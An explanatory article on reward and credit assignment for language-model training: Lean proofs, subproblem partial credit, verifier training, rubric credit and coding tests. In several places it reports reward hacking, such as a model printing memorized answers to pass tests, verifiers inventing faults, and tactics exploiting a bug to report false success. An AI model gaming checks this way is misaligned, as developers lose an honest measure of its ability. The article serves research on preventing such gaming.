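Lean catches B's false discount, which a trained scorer might miss. It accepts C's division because 12 / 2 is 6 and the step no longer refers to pens. If C's step were instead written as 12*p* × 0.75 = 12 / 2, Lean's automated arithmetic could derive it from 3*p* = 2, giving a valid proof that doesn't use C's reasoning.

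### What unfinished proofs earn

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn Lean's responses into step rewards. If the first error is at tactic *j*, tactic *k* earns

$$r_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof succeeds} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

They subtract the group's success rate from this reward and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the model tries next.

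Under this scheme, sound tactics in a failed proof never get positive credit. If every proof in the group fails, sound tactics get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1. If half succeed, the ordinary advantage of a failed proof is −1, so the first tokens of sound tactics get −1.55 and those of faulty ones get −1.60. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1, even an irrelevant line such as 12 / 2 = 6.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers. These results are the percentages of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, proved at least once in 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate problems.

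| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Both, with the same penalty for sound and faulty tactics | 58.7 | 18.1 |

Combining the rewards helped on MiniF2F but not on ProofNet. The last row suggests that most of the MiniF2F gain did not come from separating sound tactics from faulty ones. With 32 attempts, equal penalties did slightly better on MiniF2F. Credit placement mattered more, since spreading credit over all of a tactic's tokens lowered the MiniF2F score from 59.2% to 57.8%.

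AlphaProof instead discourages useless steps by giving every tactic a reward of −1, so the best proof is the shortest. Suppose a proof needs an estimated three more tactics. A tactic that leaves two keeps the expected total the same, whereas one that Lean accepts but that still leaves three adds one to it. If a proof splits into goals that need three and five tactics, its value is −5, the value of the longest branch, rather than −8, the sum of both. AlphaProof uses a learned estimate of this value to guide its search, then learns from attempts that end in a proof or a disproof.

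Many other provers give unfinished proofs no credit. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives 1 for a complete proof that Lean verifies and −1 for anything else. It still makes some use of failures, through a training task in which the model tries to prove a theorem using a summary of its earlier attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes all-or-nothing rewards as typical, but lists systems that split a theorem into smaller results, mark each with "sorry" and prove them separately. Lean can confirm that the theorem would follow from these smaller results, but this check doesn't show whether they are true or any easier to prove.

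Estimating progress therefore still takes judgment. In *IneqAgent* (2026), a language model compares each new version of an unfinished proof with the previous one and scores the progress from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to consult Lean's output and not to count longer text, cosmetic edits or unsupported claims as progress. The system uses these scores during search, where a mistake wastes computation but doesn't train the model on a bad step. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) uses 250 pairs of proofs to test models that score formal proofs, and recommends keeping formal verification as the final authority.

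Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones, some of which differ from the originals. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the new statement can still be proved or disproved, but it matters more when someone wants an answer to the original question. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found defective statements in published tests. It also found proofs that relied on a bug, since fixed, that let a tactic report success without a proper proof.

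### Credit for an unbroken run of answers

Most mathematics problems don't come with a formal proof, but their intermediate results may still have answers that a program can check. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a reference solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, ending with the original problem. The model being trained sees all four and answers them in order in a single response.

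The response earns credit only for the correct answers before its first wrong one, so a record of 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. The training program then normalizes the rewards for each question across the group and applies each advantage only to the text that answers that question.

We could split the pens problem into four questions. How many lots of three are there in 12 pens? What do the pens cost before the discount? How many pounds does the discount take off? What is the final price? The first response below slips only in the final subtraction. The others follow B, C and D from earlier.

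| Response | Answers | Correct | Credited | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late slip | 4, 8, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1, +1, +1.73, 0 |
| B | 4, 8, 0.25, 7.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −0.58, 0 |
| C | 6, 12, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −0.58, 0 |
| D | 36, 72, 18, 54 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −0.58, 0 |

B gets positive credit for its valid opening even though its final answer is wrong. Without the rule, C's lucky 6 would have earned +1.73 on the last question. The rule stops a model from skipping the earlier questions and getting credit for a later answer that it guessed or reached by another route.

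The model can also take another shortcut, because each question has to make sense on its own and a later one can reveal an earlier answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first question is how many times a ball bounces, and the second states the formula. A model that sees both could copy the formula and earn credit for the first question. No one checks the reasoning inside each answer either, so a lucky step can still earn credit if it produces the right sub-answer. Half the training responses also answer the original problem for an ordinary outcome reward, which would reinforce C's division as before.

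The main benefit should come on hard problems. Suppose a model solves the original problem 5% of the time and the first question 50% of the time. Four attempts will include both successes and failures 19% of the time on the original problem and 88% of the time on the first question. GRPO needs that mix to learn, so the first question gives it a training signal far more often.

Jiang and colleagues trained three models on 1,024 hard competition problems. With their method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 35.0% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.9% with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.3%, compared with 36.4% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 0.7 points over GRPO.

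A comparison on five of those benchmarks shows how much of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from partial credit:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO with the four questions as separate problems | 41.7 |
| Four questions in one response, credit for each correct answer | 41.9 |
| Four questions in one response, credit only for the last | 43.9 |
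| Four questions in one response, credit for the unbroken run | 44.2 |

Showing the model the questions produces nearly all of the gain, and crediting the unbroken run adds just 0.3 points. Crediting every correct answer is 2 points worse than crediting only the last. The experiment is good evidence for breaking up hard problems and for choosing the unbroken-run rule over simpler partial credit, but weak evidence that partial credit itself improves accuracy.

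The method needs a reference solution and a person or model to write good questions. Jiang and colleagues warn that one ambiguous question can block credit for all the correct work after it. They used a large DeepSeek model to write the questions, but a 4-billion-parameter model also worked fairly well, with an average of 43.0%.

### Checking the marker's reasons

A written proof with no final number to compare still needs a marker. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model, the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and give it a mark. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs first, and the verifier earned more the closer its mark *s*′ came to theirs, *s*:

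$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has the same weakness as an outcome reward for mathematics. Suppose the verifier gives response B a 0 for the mistaken reason that 12 / 3 isn't 4. If the expert also gave B a 0, the verifier gets full reward even though the fault it found doesn't exist and it missed the real one.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's score, so a correct mark with invented faults receives little reward. The second model's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. Because the same model was used for training and measurement, some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that this model scores highly.

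The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where *R*<sub>proof</sub> is the verifier's mark. *R*<sub>self</sub> depends on how close the model's own mark is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it reports are real. If the second check finds nothing wrong with the self-assessment, the rewards are:

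| Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof can earn partial credit if the model identifies what is wrong with it. This creates an incentive to look for errors, and fixing them before finishing earns a higher reward. But as with SGPO, the reward applies to the whole response, including its errors.

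To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each and used the second check to discard false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human marking altogether. Repetition helps with faults that the verifier sometimes detects, but not with kinds of fault it never detects. If the verifier has a 10% chance of catching a fault on each run, 64 independent runs would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time.

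Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The results show that trained verifiers can support very strong proof writing, but not how much the second check or the half marks contributed.

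### Credit for each criterion

Medical advice and scientific explanations are harder still to mark, because there are many good answers. Developers often have a judge check a response against a list of criteria and then combine the results into one score, as the rubric reward model does for mathematics. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the criteria separate for longer. If criterion *j* is worth *s*ⱼ points, its credit in response *i* is

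$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar{z}_j)}{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell}$$

where *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *z̄*ⱼ is the share of the group that meets it. The formula assumes that every criterion is worth a positive number of points.

Suppose a question about a child's fever has two equally weighted criteria. Half the responses in the group meet the first, explaining when to see a doctor, and three quarters meet the second, giving a safe dose. Compared with the group average, a response that meets only the first gets +0.25 for it and −0.375 for the second. An ordinary method adds these and gives every token −0.125, so the sound advice about seeing a doctor becomes less likely.

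CoCA assigns each criterion's credit to tokens by comparing the model's next-token predictions with and without that criterion in the prompt. Tokens where the predictions change most receive most of the credit. In the example, the +0.25 would mostly go to the text about seeing a doctor. The −0.375 is harder to place because the safe dose is missing, but it could fall where the model would have mentioned the dose if the criterion had been in its prompt.

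The overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion in 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of science responses. Some of these conflicts may have involved only minor criteria. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.5% on seven benchmarks when trained with CoCA, compared with 60.3% with ordinary rubric training. It gained 3.8 points on MedQA and 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Both are multiple-choice tests with known answers, so the gains don't depend entirely on the judge's preferences.

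In a control that few step-reward studies include, Zhu and colleagues kept the same token weights but shuffled their positions within each response. The average score fell to 53.1%, below the model's 55.3% before training. Spreading credit evenly is therefore much safer than concentrating it in the wrong places. The control also shows that CoCA puts credit in useful places, although a language model still decides whether a response meets each criterion.

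### All the tests or some of them

The team that trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, in 2025 rewarded only programs that passed every sampled test. A program that passed nine of ten tests got no reward, though it was probably closer to correct than one that crashed. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that if the team had rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the model could have learned to print memorized answers to public tests or handle only simple edge cases without solving the problem.

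Suppose the task is to write a program that prices any number of pens, and three of the ten tests check the price of zero pens. A program that always returns 0 passes those three. If the other programs in a group of four crash, the rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the useless program an advantage of +1.73. A fully correct program would get the same advantage if the other three failed every test, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between 0.3 and 1.

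The all-or-nothing rule avoids this, but it also gives no credit to a program with one rounding error. The unbroken-run rule is hard to apply to code because tests usually don't build on one another. The fraction of tests passed doesn't show which lines are right, so the credit still goes to the whole program.

All-or-nothing rewards depend heavily on the quality of the tests, since a single faulty test can make a correct program fail. To train DeepCoder, Luo, Tan and colleagues kept only problems whose official solutions passed all their tests. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, each problem needed at least five tests, and if a problem had many, programs were scored on the 15 hardest. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. That supports the training recipe as a whole but doesn't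 show that fractional rewards would have done worse. Under either rule, wrong programs can also earn rewards if the tests miss their errors.

### Actions that make sense only later

Agents use tools, search the web and change files over many turns. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup where attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One bad early tool call can ruin dozens of sensible actions, and an outcome reward penalizes them all.

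Many of these actions can't be checked when the agent takes them. Suppose an agent has to find the shop with the lowest price for the pens. A search that returns nothing could waste time or rule out a shop the agent would otherwise have tried. Opening an old price list looks like progress until the agent learns that the prices have changed. A program can confirm that a command ran without an error, but that is little evidence that running it was a good idea. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined most closely, 32 proposed ways to cope with this lack of reliable checks on individual actions.

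One method, hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses known outcomes to compare how often an agent takes an action overall with how often it does so in successful attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts. It opens the shop's current price list in 40% of all attempts but in 80% of successful ones. Because the action is twice as common in successful attempts, attempts that include it succeed 60% of the time, twice the average. The agent can then get credit for opening the list even in an attempt that later fails.

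This comparison can mislead if something outside the record affects both the action and the outcome. For example, the agent may open the price list only when the shop's website is working, and succeed because the website is working, not because it opened the list. Zhang proves that sometimes we can't tell from a text record even whether an action helped or hurt.

A simple case shows why. An agent has two search tools and succeeds every time. For reasons the record doesn't show, it uses tool 1 when a certain server is busy and tool 2 when the server is free, each half the time. Here are two ways the tools might work:

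| | Tool 1, server busy | Tool 1, server free | Tool 2, server busy | Tool 2, server free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Second possibility | Works | Fails | Works | Works |

Both cases produce the same record, because the agent never uses tool 1 when the server is free or tool 2 when it is busy. But always choosing tool 1 would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always choosing tool 2 in the first case, and 50 points less often in the second. Even a better judge with more records of this kind couldn't tell the two cases apart.

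Going back to the same situation and trying the other tool would settle it. This is an agent's version of VinePPO's fresh continuations, but it requires restoring files, web pages and any other hidden conditions as well as the text. Zhang also recommends repeating the same action from the same restored state to measure how much the results vary by chance. Developers can restore the state fairly easily in a sealed coding environment, but doing so may be impossible on a live website, and an agent can't return to the point before it sent an email or placed an order.
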